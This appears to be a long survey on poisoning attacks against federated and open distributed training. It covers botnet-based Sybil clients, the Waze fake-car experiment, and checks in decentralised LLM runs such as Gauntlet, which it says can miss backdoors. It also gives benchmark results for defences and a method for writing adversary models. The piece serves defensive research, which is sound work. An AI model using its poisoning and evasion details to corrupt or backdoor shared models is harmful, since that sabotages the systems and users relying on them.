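The hybrid attack needed the image generator to be effective. With five compromised devices, it caused a 47.8-point drop, but the drop was only 6.5 points when the fake clients used copies of the real images instead of generated ones. The updates produced from copies were too similar for the attacker to learn how much honest updates vary.

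Norm bounding, which limits the size of each update, is weaker near the end of training, because honest updates shrink while the fake clients keep sending updates at the maximum size. In one CIFAR-10 test, the fake clients' influence grew after about round 1,500 of 2,000, when honest updates had fallen below the limit. A tighter limit helps but slows honest learning. With 53 fake clients, about 5% of the network, the attack lowered accuracy by 44.1 points at a limit of 2 and by 7.8 points at a limit of 0.5. Without an attack, the tighter limit lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 78.9%.

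The damage also depends on the task. On FEMNIST, no attacker who controlled 5% of clients lowered accuracy by more than about four points under any of these rules.

These results are compatible with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, because the smallest share of attacker-controlled devices that Mozaffari and colleagues tested was 5%. That is 50 times the proposed limit for data poisoning and 500 times the limit for model poisoning. The two groups mainly disagree about which networks matter. Shejwalkar and colleagues start from a billion phones behind Google's defences, while Mozaffari and colleagues include small networks with weak admission checks.

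### What would $100,000 buy?

The same budget can buy an attacker very different shares of the devices in different networks. Besides using fake and compromised clients, an attacker could buy phones for $25 each. Because a bought phone is genuine hardware, it can pass attestation if the attacker leaves its software unchanged and only feeds it false data. But it has no real user whose data the attacker could copy.

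| Type of client | Number for $100,000 | Share, 10,000 genuine clients | Share, 1 million | Share, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, $1 | 100,000 | 91% | 9.1% | 0.01% |
| Bought phone, $25 | 4,000 | 29% | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| Compromised, $100 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Even at $1 per fake client, an attacker would need about $100,000 to control 0.01% of a network of a billion phones. The same amount would buy a large majority in a network of 10,000 clients.

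The prices are rough assumptions, and the table leaves out the cost of writing and maintaining the attack. Fake clients may cost much less than $1 each, since one computer can emulate many phones. Compromised clients would cost less than $100 each if more than 1% of infected devices had the app. Prices might rise if an attacker tried to buy a large part of a botnet at once.

### How large are real botnets?

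Criminals have infected far more than 100,000 devices at a time. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) puts that botnet at over 10 million devices running the open-source version of Android, which lacks Google's security protections. The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity*, a public warning from June 2025, gives the number only as "millions" and lists streaming boxes, projectors, digital picture frames and car entertainment systems. Some devices came with malware already installed, and others were infected by apps that owners had to download during set-up.

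Kimwolf is a botnet made up mainly of Android television boxes. In *Kimwolf Exposed*, the Chinese security lab XLab estimates that it had infected more than 1.8 million devices. XLab took over one of the internet domains that infected boxes contact for instructions, and saw about 2.7 million different internet addresses in three days in December 2025. One box may account for several of these addresses, because a home's address can change. XLab also missed some devices, since it saw only part of the botnet and many boxes were switched off at any given moment. It counted 1.83 million addresses on the busiest day. The daily count later fell to about 200,000, partly because the operators moved the boxes to new control servers that XLab couldn't observe.

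The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports a total of more than three million devices across Kimwolf and three other botnets in March 2026. Most were video recorders, webcams and Wi-Fi routers.

In late October 2026, Google and other companies shut down XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Google concluded the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malware.

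The table shows the share an attacker would have if every infected device joined a network as an extra client. These shares are upper limits. The rows overlap because Kimwolf is one of the four botnets in the Justice Department's total.

| Botnet | Infected devices | Share, 1 billion genuine clients | Share, 10 million | Share, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADBOX 2.0 | 10 million | 1% | 50% | 99% |
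| Kimwolf and three others | 3 million | 0.3% | 23% | 97% |
| Kimwolf | 1.8 million | 0.18% | 15% | 95% |
| XCPE | 1.3 million | 0.13% | 12% | 93% |
| Kimwolf, later daily count | 200,000 | 0.02% | 2% | 67% |

These counts support Shejwalkar and colleagues on the high figures. An attacker with 25% of Gboard's installations would need 25 times as many devices as BADBOX 2.0 had. But they weaken the argument that a large botnet is too expensive to be realistic, since every botnet in the table has more than 100,000 devices, which is 0.01% of a billion.

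### Why an infected device may not be a malicious client

Most of these infected devices were television boxes, cameras and routers, which could not have taken part in training a phone keyboard. None of the counts shows a botnet of millions of ordinary certified phones.

The device also has to run the training app. If 1% of BADBOX 2.0's devices had a particular app, as in the pricing rule above, the attacker would control 100,000 clients, or 0.01% of a network of a billion. This matches the proposed limit only by coincidence, because the 1% is illustrative.

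An attacker can install the app on more devices, but the server may refuse them. BADBOX 2.0's devices lacked Google's certification, so a server that requires attestation would probably reject them. Certification can also fail, as it did with XCPE. According to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026), Videostrong exploited a gap in Google's certification testing by loading the malicious code only after a box first started. Google says it has since changed its review process.

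Model poisoning also requires system-level or root access to the device. Android normally keeps apps separate, so malware inside a game can't rewrite a keyboard app's model updates. XCPE had system-level access and could install apps silently, run commands and simulate key presses. Kimwolf tries to get root access and can also run commands. An operator with such access could probably add a training client to many boxes, but someone would still have to write the client.

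Botnet operators have had little reason to poison shared models. Google describes BADBOX 2.0 as a tool for advertising fraud, and XLab found that Kimwolf mostly relayed internet traffic for other people. Neither account mentions an attempt to poison a shared model, which fits the argument that criminals have more profitable uses for infected devices.

However, an attacker doesn't have to give up those profits or build a botnet. The U.S. Justice Department says the operators of Kimwolf and the other three botnets sold access to other criminals. Videostrong also loaded its partners' malware onto its boxes for money, so a rival company could in principle pay to add a training attack while the boxes kept earning money in other ways.

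An attacker can also use a botnet to fake clients without running any training code on the infected devices. Many of these devices serve as residential proxies, which let a customer send traffic through someone else's home connection. An attacker could run thousands of emulated phones on a few computers and make each one appear to connect from a different home. A limit of one client per internet address would then offer little protection.

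XCPE also weakens the argument that an attacker with a very large share of the devices would probably control the server. A device manufacturer can control every box it sells while another company runs the training. If that company trained a model only on Videostrong's boxes, the manufacturer could control nearly all of the clients without any access to the server.

### Which share is defensible for which network?

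The assumed percentage of malicious clients is easier to defend if it is based on a count. The designer can estimate how many clients of each kind an attacker could get, divide the total by the number of clients in the network, and raise the result if the attacker's devices are likely to be online more often than honest ones.

For hundreds of millions of phones with working attestation, reasonable central estimates of the attacker's share are 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, but these are too uncertain to serve as hard limits. Planning for 1% sacrifices little accuracy, since norm bounding usually lost less than one point at that share. To control 1% of a billion phones, an attacker would need a botnet as large as BADBOX 2.0 made up entirely of phones that run the app.

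The same percentages are much less safe to assume in a smaller network. In a network of one million phones, 0.1% is 1,000 phones, which would cost about $25,000. A competitor could easily afford that, and could buy about 1% for $250,000. A designer should therefore allow for at least a few percent of clients supplying false data, even if attestation keeps out every emulator.

If a network admits anyone, the designer can't justify assuming that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of devices, because that share depends on the attacker's budget. An attacker can hold half of the network by adding as many fake clients as there are genuine ones. At $1 per fake client, matching 10,000 genuine clients would cost $10,000. Unless the designer makes identities more expensive or limits how many can join, the designer has to assume that the attacker could hold a majority.

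The attacker's share of connected devices needs a separate estimate for each model and manufacturer, because one flaw or one dishonest manufacturer can affect every unit at once. The share may be close to zero for one brand of camera and close to 100% for another. If no manufacturer supplies more than 10% of the clients, a single dishonest one can control at most 10% of the network through its own products, but a manufacturer that supplies every client could control the whole network.

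An attacker can't control just 0.1% of a group of ten hospitals, since one hospital is already 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker would take over an institution with contracts and professional security staff. They also tested poisoning the data of a small percentage of such institutions' customers or patients, which had almost no effect under plain averaging. A hospital whose labels are all wrong is a more serious threat. In the experiment by Tertulino and colleagues, two such hospitals out of ten were enough to make the averaged model worse than guessing. A designer should therefore count whole institutions, and for a group of ten it is reasonable to plan for one or two malicious members.

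## What has happened in networks that admit strangers?

Researchers have shown on a live service that one computer can pose as a thousand phones. Several groups have also trained language models with help from strangers' machines. The published accounts of these systems describe defences much more than actual attacks.

### A thousand fake cars on Waze

Waze is a navigation app that estimates traffic from the positions of its users' phones. Like a federated learning server, Waze's server has to combine reports from devices it can't inspect. For *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) attacked the live service to find out how many fake devices it would accept.

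The Waze experiments began with emulated phones that were fed false GPS positions. One such phone could report an accident anywhere on the map. On an empty road, it could also make Waze show a traffic jam by posing as a single slow car. For a highway with a 65 mph limit, Waze showed congestion when the estimated speed fell below 40 mph.

When cars disagreed, Waze gave extra weight to the majority. Wang and colleagues worked out the rule by driving groups of fast and slow fake cars past the same point. If the larger group has M cars at speed v, the smaller group has m cars, and the average speed of all the cars is a, the estimate is

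(vM + am) / (M + m)

Suppose three real cars pass at 65 mph and two fake ones at 10 mph. The average is 43 mph, but Waze's estimate is about 56 mph, so the road looks clear. If the attacker adds two more fake cars, the estimate drops to about 20 mph and Waze shows a jam. Waze's estimate favours the majority, so, like the median, it protects honest users only while they are the majority.

A laptop could run only ten emulators at once. To simulate more cars, Wang and colleagues intercepted the traffic between their own phone and Waze's server, learned the app's commands, and wrote a short script that sent the same commands. A single server with 2 GB of memory then simulated 1,000 cars, using 2% of its processor and one internet address. One script could also register 1,000 accounts a day. The newest version of the app required verification by text message, but an attacker could avoid this by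 using an older version's commands.

In the middle of the night, the researchers simulated all 1,000 fake cars driving at 15 mph along a remote highway in Texas. A traffic jam appeared on Waze after five minutes and stayed until the hour-long test ended. The researchers chose empty roads to avoid misleading real drivers, and stopped two experiments when real users came near. The test shows that Waze accepted 1,000 fake devices from one computer, but because the road was empty, it does not show how many an attacker would need on a busy one.

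Wang and colleagues reported their findings to Google, which owns Waze. A version of the app released in April 2016 sent less location data. This made it harder to track individual users, which the researchers had also shown was possible. They still considered fake devices an unsolved problem. They could also use scripts to send false positions to Foursquare, Uber, Tinder and Yik Yak.

The proposed defence relies on physical meetings. The server asks one phone to broadcast a random Wi-Fi name, and a phone in a nearby car sends the name back to prove that it is near. In tests on a highway, this worked 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres. A scripted car has no physical location, so an attacker has to use physical phones to link fake cars to real ones. In a simulation, partly hiding 3,000 fake cars took 60,000 such links, spread over 500 physical phones. The drawback is that the server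 learns which users have been near each other.

### Staged attacks on real machines

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol for volunteers who train a model together on public data, without a trusted server. Everyone knows which examples each volunteer should use at each step, and each volunteer publishes a fingerprint of its gradient before the group combines them. Randomly chosen volunteers then recompute other volunteers' gradients. The group bans any volunteer whose fingerprint doesn't match the recomputed gradient, or who makes a false accusation. Centred clipping limits the damage attackers can do before they are caught.

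A newcomer has to compute correct gradients for many steps in a row before its work counts. An attacker who registers 100 identities therefore has to do the work of 100 volunteers, so influence depends on computing power rather than the number of identities.

In the main test, seven of the 16 machines training an image classifier were malicious. They behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. With one random checker and one random target per step, an honest machine initially checks a malicious one in about 26% of steps. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strict clipping and two checkers per step, the model recovered from every attack tested. Using two checkers took an eighth of the computing power.

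*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different defence on 1,000 machines from three cloud providers. The defence gave more influence to machines whose past updates had improved the model, and made new identities wait before they could take part in important votes. With 300 fake identities added, the network's votes on whether to accept a new model were right 84.2% of the time.

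Both tests used real machines, but the researchers controlled the attackers, so the results show how well the defences worked against particular attacks, not what strangers do when they join.

### Four runs with real strangers

Strangers took part in four recent runs, all of which trained language models. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Templar-1B, and *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run that used the same scoring system. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the third run, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth, which trained a model called Pluralis-8B.

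| Run | What outsiders did | Hardware | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | Trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model | No fixed minimum, but the design assumed about one H100 chip | 15 updates per round for 20,000 rounds |
| INTELLECT-2 | Generated practice answers for a 32-billion-parameter model | Consumer graphics cards or better | Two weeks of experiments |
| Covenant-72B | Trained a 72-billion-parameter model | At least eight B200 data-centre chips each | Up to 20 updates per round, at least 70 identities in total |
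| Pluralis-8B | Trained one part of an 8.6-billion-parameter model | Mostly consumer graphics cards, with a fast enough connection | 330 outside machines over 40 days |

The operators call all four runs permissionless, meaning that nobody has to approve a participant's identity in advance. By contrast, Lidin and colleagues note that the training runs for INTELLECT-1 (an earlier model from the makers of INTELLECT-2) and Consilience (trained on the Psyche network) accepted only approved participants.

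The people who describe each run also built or operated the system, so they have a stake in their claims about its security.

### Paying for useful updates

Participants in Templar-1B earned cryptocurrency through Bittensor, a blockchain network. Payment attracts free-riders, and Lidin and colleagues describe two ways to cheat. A participant could copy another's update and submit it before the deadline, or register several times and send the same update under each name.

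Their scoring system, Gauntlet, estimates whether an update is useful. A validator, a participant that checks the others, measures the model's error on some text, applies a scaled-down version of the update, and measures the error again. If the error falls from 3.000 to 2.994, for example, the update scores 0.006. Scores vary a lot between rounds, so Gauntlet ranks participants against each other and keeps a running rating for each one.

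To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own text to train on. An update trained on this text should reduce the error more on it than on random text. For example, if the error falls by 0.010 on the assigned text and 0.006 on random text, the participant passes that round. A copied update has no such advantage, so over many rounds the copier should pass about as often as it fails. The score depends on the balance of passes and failures, so the copier's score stays near zero.

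Faster checks cover missed deadlines, badly formatted updates and out-of-date models. Each failure multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce that part to about 24% of its original value. The payment formula also squares the scores, which rewards one strong participant more than several weak ones. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, someone who ran ten chips as one participant would earn ten times as much as someone who ran them as ten participants.

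Each round averaged 15 updates, but the validators could run the full test on only five participants, so at least ten updates went in without a test of their effect on the model's error. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant could send a harmful update before its score falls, and that some malicious behaviour might escape detection altogether. As a precaution, they scaled all updates to the same size before averaging them. They report that this "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers", which implies that some participants did send bad updates. They don't say how many did, what the updates contained, or whether they were deliberate.

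Gauntlet's test can also miss backdoors. An update that teaches the model to respond wrongly to a rare phrase could still score well if it improves the model on ordinary text, because random test text would almost never contain that phrase.

### What Covenant-72B recorded

An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round of Covenant-72B, but only 16.9 updates were used. The operators capped each round at 20 updates and kept spare participants to replace any that dropped out, so the other 7.5 should not be read as attacks. The cap may not explain the whole gap, because the average round used fewer than 20 updates. Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet also rejected updates that seemed low-quality or in bad faith, such as suspected copies, but they give no separate count of these.

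The number of separate participants is also uncertain. The blockchain recorded at least 70 identities. Lidin and colleagues treat 70 as the minimum number of participants because an identity can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 people or companies.

Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 updates per round, so each participant supplied about 6% of a round's updates. This is about 600 times the attacker share of 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for model poisoning in large phone networks. Anyone with eight B200 chips and a good enough score could supply that 6%. Joining honestly is expensive, but one participant has far more influence than one phone in a round of 300.

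### Keeping sensitive jobs away from outsiders

The operators of INTELLECT-2 and Pluralis-8B reduced the risk by limiting what outsiders could do. In INTELLECT-2, outsiders ran the current model on maths and programming problems and sent back its answers. A trusted cluster used these answers to train the model, so outsiders could not send model updates. Outsiders still did most of the computing, about 4.5 times as much as the trusted cluster.

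Jaghouar and colleagues designed most of their checks to stop outsiders from saving effort:

- **Using a cheaper model:** each answer comes with a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which a validator can check up to 100 times faster than the outsider can generate the answer.
- **Disguising a cheaper model:** an outsider could write an answer with a small model and then run the correct model over it to get a valid fingerprint. The validator therefore checks whether the correct model would have been likely to choose those words.
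- **Stopping early:** an answer must reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model gave at least a 10% chance to ending.
- **Choosing easy problems:** a formula picks each machine's problems, and the validator can repeat the calculation.

If a machine sends a file that fails the checks, the system penalises the machine and removes it from the run. The system can also block the machine's internet address.

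One check is fairly weak. Outsiders also report whether each answer was correct, using a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The validator checks that these values are within the allowed range, so a false 1 would pass this check. Unless another part of the system grades the answer again, an outsider could teach the model that wrong answers are right.

Pluralis-8B let outsiders change the model's parameters, but only in the middle five of its seven consecutive parts. The company's own machines handled the first and last parts and did all the averaging. Splitting the model also makes it harder to steal, because each outside machine holds only one part. An attacker would need machines in all five middle parts to collect them, and would still lack the other two.

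Outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. A new machine usually had an out-of-date copy of its part of the model, so it only received corrections for 400 steps, then processed real data for another 100 without affecting the average. This waiting period keeps old parameters out of the model, but an attacker could wait for it to end, because it doesn't test honesty as the waiting period in Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol does.

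Pluralis-8B's software also shuts itself down if it detects a failed graphics card, invalid numbers or repeated problems with averaging. This handles faults in honest machines, but an attacker could remove the code. Avraham and colleagues say that the system verifies each newcomer's software to prevent malicious behaviour. That check is important because the servers combine parameters with a weighted average, not a robust rule. Each machine's weight depends on how much data it reports having processed, so an attacker who got past the check could gain influence by exaggerating that amount.

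### What carries over to phones and sensors

Waze is closer to a phone network than any of the four training runs, because its clients are phones, its accounts are free, and its server can't verify sensor readings. The main lesson is that an app's own software doesn't keep out scripts that imitate it. A phone network that relies on the official app to limit each user to one client therefore needs a further check, such as attestation.

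The training runs used machines much more powerful than many edge devices. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a machine in Pluralis-8B might need a connection of 113 to 186 megabits per second, while McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone would upload at 8 megabits per second or less. Luo and colleagues say that many edge devices can't store or run a whole large language model, though they might train a few layers of one.

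The best checks in these runs also depend on public data. Gauntlet can assign text to a participant only because everyone trains on the same public collection, and the recomputation in Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol also requires shared public data. A server could still test whether each phone's update improves the model on public text, but a nurse's update full of drug names might fail that test while improving the keyboard for other nurses. Secure aggregation would also rule out the test.

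Reputation is also harder to build on phones. A data-centre machine can stay in a run for weeks, long enough to earn a rating or complete a trial period, but many phones take part too rarely for that. Blocking internet addresses, as INTELLECT-2 can, would be less effective against phones too. Luo and colleagues note that devices on mobile networks change address often, so a banned device could soon return and an honest one might inherit its blocked address.

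Limits on what outsiders can do carry over more easily to phone networks. The operator can keep averaging on trusted servers, as Google does, and let phones change only part of the model. It could also test each new version before releasing it. None of these measures requires knowing who owns each phone.

### The record of real attacks

Attackers have poisoned learning systems in use, including Gmail's spam filter, but there is much less evidence from collaborative training. The papers on Templar-1B and Covenant-72B mention bad updates and suspected copying, but neither documents a successful attempt to ruin the model or plant a backdoor.

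The finished models are some evidence against major sabotage, since an attack that seriously reduced general ability would probably have shown up in their results. Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in the ordinary way on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Templar-1B also performed about as well as a comparable model trained without strangers.

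A smaller attack might not noticeably lower test accuracy. Suppose a model gets 85% of 10,000 test questions right. The choice of questions alone gives that figure a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points, so a loss of half a point could easily be chance. A company with millions of test examples can measure accuracy more precisely, but to learn how accurate the model would have been without the attacker, it would have to train the model again using only clients it knew to be honest.

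Training also goes wrong for ordinary reasons. Late in the Covenant-72B run, the model stopped improving, and the operators got it improving again by reducing the effect of each update. While preparing INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues found that a standard tool for speeding up code made their models collapse late in training, probably because of one faulty piece of generated code. Operators who see a model stall or collapse have good reason to suspect their own software first, and if a change of settings helps, they may never look for an attacker.

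A backdoor is even less likely to appear in the record. Companies may also keep quiet about an attack they find, because reporting it could damage trust in their product. So even if no attacks on phone keyboards had been reported, that would be weak evidence that nobody had tried, or that nobody had succeeded on a small scale.

Open runs are easier to investigate afterwards than phone networks with secure aggregation, which may leave nothing to search. Templar-1B's participants put their updates in online storage that others in the network could read, with a reliable record of when each one arrived. If those files still exist, researchers could search them for attacks that the operators missed.

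## How is an adversary model written for a particular network?

To write an adversary model, a designer describes the network and the attacker, then compares the share of a round the attacker could control with the share the defence can withstand. Each entry in the model should be specific enough for a colleague to dispute.

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) gives a short adversary model for clients that train a shared detector of online threats. It assumes that the attackers know the shared model but not the aggregation rule, and have no access to honest clients. They control up to 5% of clients for data poisoning or 1% for model poisoning, and want to make the detector worse at everything. Because these assumptions are explicit, a reader can question them. For example, a criminal might gain more from a detector that missed only their own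 attacks.

### What to write down

1. **Admission.** State what a newcomer must show in order to join, and what that costs an attacker.
2. **Membership.** Count the registered clients, and break the total down by manufacturer, model and gateway.
3. **Availability.** Estimate how often honest devices are online, both on average and at the quietest hour. Assume that the attacker's devices are always online unless something prevents it.
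4. **Checks.** List the checks the server performs and what each one misses. Say whether the server can see individual updates, and whether it recognises a client that returns.
5. **Aims.** Name who could gain from a worse model, from errors on particular inputs, or from learning about the training data.
6. **Knowledge.** Say whether the attacker knows the current model, the aggregation rule and honest clients' updates.
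7. **Coordination and timing.** Say whether malicious clients share a plan, wait for favourable rounds or change tactics.
8. **Budget.** Convert the attacker's money and access into a number of compromised devices and a number of fake clients.
9. **Condition.** State what the defence requires of every round, and calculate how often the attacker could violate it.

The software a designer starts from may have no defence against poisoning. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated learning platforms, 11 of which have no such defence. The server may also be untrustworthy. Dang and colleagues distinguish servers that are trusted, servers that follow the rules but try to learn private data, and servers that are partly compromised.

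An aim can belong in an adversary model even if the attacker wouldn't profit from it directly. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers with different aims can help each other. Someone who poisons the training data can make a model memorise more of it, which makes it easier for a user of the finished model to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The poisoner could sell this help without wanting the information themselves.

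### An invented network

This example uses an invented network of 100,000 registered devices, of which 500 are compromised and always online. The 99,500 honest devices are each online a tenth of the time, so about 9,950 are available at any moment. The attacker therefore controls 0.5% of the registered devices but about 4.8% of the available ones (500 of 10,450). The server picks 200 available devices at random in each of 2,000 rounds.

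If 2,000 fake clients can also join and stay online, the attacker has 2,500 of 12,450 available devices, or about 20%. At the prices Mozaffari and colleagues assumed, the 500 compromised devices would cost $50,000 and the 2,000 fake clients only $2,000.

Suppose also that honest clients' data differ enough to make B² equal to 2, which puts the breakdown point at one quarter. The defence then needs fewer than 50 of the 200 clients in each round to be malicious. Without fake clients, an average round contains about ten malicious clients, and the chance of 50 or more in any of the 2,000 rounds is less than one in a trillion. With fake clients, the average is 40, and about 5% of rounds, or about 100 in total, have 50 or more.

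The defence guarantees nothing in those 100 rounds, and the error can still be large in the others. With B² = 2 and f malicious clients out of n, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to f/(n − 4f). With 200 clients, this factor is about 0.06 if ten are malicious, 1 if 40 are, and 12 if 49 are. The fake clients therefore make the unavoidable error about 16 times as large in an average round.

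### Which assumption matters most?

The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the network with 2,000 fake clients. "Almost none" means the chance of even one such round in all of training is about 1% or less.

| Change | Attacker's share of available devices | Rounds that reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20.1% | 5% |
| No fake clients | 4.8% | Almost none |
| 1,000 fake clients | 13.1% | Almost none |
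| 4,000 fake clients | 31.1% | 98% |
| 1,000 compromised devices instead of 500 | 23.3% | 30% |
| Honest devices online 20% of the time | 11.2% | Almost none |
| Honest devices online 5% of the time | 33.4% | Over 99% |
| Attacker's devices online 10% of the time | 2.5% | Almost none |
| 400 clients per round | 20.1% | 0.9% |
| B² = 1, so the limit is one third | 20.1% | Almost none |
| B² = 3, so the limit is one fifth | 20.1% | 54% |

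Admission and availability matter most here. Halving the time that honest devices spend online has the same effect on the attacker's share as doubling the number of malicious devices. A designer may therefore gain more from measuring availability than from settling whether 500 or 1,000 devices are compromised. The attacker's share can also rise well above its average for short periods. Even without fake clients, it would reach 20% whenever only 2% of honest devices were online.

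B² matters almost as much, but it is harder to measure because the server would need to know which clients are honest and how their gradients differ at every stage of training. A trial with trusted devices could give a rough estimate, but the designer should also check whether the defence still holds if B² is one higher than estimated.

Larger rounds help less, because the attacker's average share stays at 20%. Under Allouah and colleagues' conservative condition, the server would need about 1,750 clients per round for a 99% chance of keeping the attacker's share below one quarter throughout training.

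Stopping the attacker's devices from taking part so often would be more useful. In this network, the server picks an average honest device about three times in 2,000 rounds and a malicious one about 32 times. Maric and Abbas suggest limiting the weight of clients that take part much more often than honest ones normally do. If no client counted more often than a typical honest device, the attacker's share would fall to about 2.5%. To get back to 20%, the attacker would need about 24,500 fake clients instead of 2,000. The limit works only if the server can recognise returning clients, and it reduces the influence of honest people whose phones are often online.

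Storing every client's latest update, as Otsuka and colleagues propose, would also reduce the attacker's share to 2.5%. But the server receives an update from each honest device only about once every 620 rounds, so most of the stored updates would be badly out of date.

### What did the 2025 benchmark find?

Once the model is written, the designer can test a defence against it. The largest common test so far is the FLPoison benchmark, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, used to run 15 attacks against 17 defences. They tested every pairing on two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), with two training algorithms, and with both even and uneven data, making 2,040 settings in total.

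Clients trained for one local pass per round in one algorithm and five in the other. The table shows MNIST accuracy averaged over the defences. In the Min-Max attack, the attacker sends the most harmful update it can find that is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

| Attack | One pass, even data | One pass, uneven data | Five passes, even data | Five passes, uneven data |
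|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% | 98.5% | 91.4% |
| Random noise | 58.0% | 66.2% | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Reversed sign | 51.5% | 42.3% | 81.4% | 56.6% |
| A Little Is Enough | 88.7% | 31.6% | 53.1% | 56.8% |
| Min-Max | 87.2% | 27.6% | 91.4% | 35.2% |
| Mimic | 95.9% | 91.2% | 96.9% | 90.8% |

Min-Max was the most damaging attack in the table with uneven data, but a designer who tested only with even data would conclude that it does little harm. A Little Is Enough lowered accuracy severely with uneven data and one local pass, but with five passes the data split made little difference. On CIFAR-10 it hardly worked, lowering average accuracy only from 71.2% to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the formula that sets the size of its changes, which would need adjusting by hand for each dataset.

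The best defence depended on the attacker's goal. The next table shows average accuracy under attacks meant to lower it, and the average success rate of targeted attacks, most of which were backdoors.

| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Targeted attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 54.5% |
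| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 46.3% |

FLTrust, which keeps a clean dataset on the server, protected accuracy best but let through nearly half of the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum stopped most of those attacks, but on MNIST it protected accuracy less well than plain averaging. Bucketing was the worst of all 17 defences at protecting accuracy, at 38.5% on MNIST, although it had helped in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments. These averages across attacks help compare defences, but a real attacker would choose whichever attack works best. A designer should therefore look at the worst result among the attacks the adversary model allows.

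Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of malicious clients on MNIST from 5 to 24 out of 50. Accuracy fell by about one point under FLTrust, about 20 points under FLAME and about 35 points under Krum. Krum's guarantee covers at most 23 malicious clients out of 50, one fewer than the highest number tested.

### What happens when fewer clients take part?

Every client took part in every round of the benchmark, so its results can't show how participation affects a defence. In *SWB-DM*, Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues (2026) varied participation in 448 smaller tests on CIFAR-10. They had 20 clients and usually drew ten or two per round. The table shows average accuracy after ten rounds with 20% of all clients malicious.

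| Defence | Half of clients per round | A tenth of clients per round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57.9% | 47.3% |
| Median | 52.5% | 25.9% |
| Krum | 34.6% | 44.8% |
| FLTrust | 56.5% | 53.9% |
| SWB-DM | 44.2% | 15.8% |

The researchers' version of the median returned the lower of two values when only two clients took part. In one run with 30% of clients malicious, an attack that reversed the honest direction kept the model's accuracy at 10%, the level of guessing, for all 20 rounds. Krum can't compare neighbours meaningfully with two clients. In another run, it copied a malicious update in round 7, and nearly every parameter in the model became an invalid number. A simple check on the number of clients in the round would have prevented this, and their guarded version of Krum blocked the run.

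SWB-DM, the paper's own defence, stores old updates from every client. With two clients per round, about a third of clients would not yet have taken part after ten rounds, so the low score is partly due to the short test. The score improved with more rounds.

The researchers also tested Bulyan, which combines Krum with a kind of trimmed mean and needs at least 4f + 3 clients to withstand f malicious ones. With 11 clients per round, it reached about 52% under two strong attacks when they set f to 2, and 10% when 30% of clients were malicious and they set f to 3. The drop occurs where the theory predicts, but the boundary is less sharp than it looks because f was estimated from the whole population. If four of 20 clients are malicious, a random round of 11 contains three or more of them about 37% of the time, so Bulyan survived some rounds that its guarantee didn't cover.

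### Common faults in published tests

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed the tests in 50 papers on defences and repeated some of them under harder conditions. Their findings and those of Chen and colleagues point to several common faults:

- **Easy data.** About 30% of the papers used only MNIST. When 20% of clients were malicious, the trimmed mean lost almost no accuracy on MNIST but as much as 50% on CIFAR-10.
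- **Data that is too even.** About half of the papers gave every client similar data. With clothing pictures, making the data more uneven lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack from 80% to 59%, but only from 88% to 86% without an attack. A second way of splitting the data gave groups of clients nearly identical data, and the attack did less harm. A test should therefore report how it split the data.
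- **A fixed set of clients.** Only 24% of the papers tested a large network in which few clients take part at a time, so the others could overlook the problem of short client histories.
- **A fixed number of attackers in each round.** This can exaggerate the threat. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server draws ten of 100 clients, an attacker would have to control 71 of them to have at least four in 99% of rounds. It can also hide the threat. In the invented network, a test with exactly 40 malicious clients in every round would never reach the limit of 50.
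- **A known number of attackers.** Some tests, including those by Mozaffari and colleagues, give the defence the true number for each round, which a real server could only estimate.
- **Attacks that ignore the defence.** About 40% of the papers used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels.
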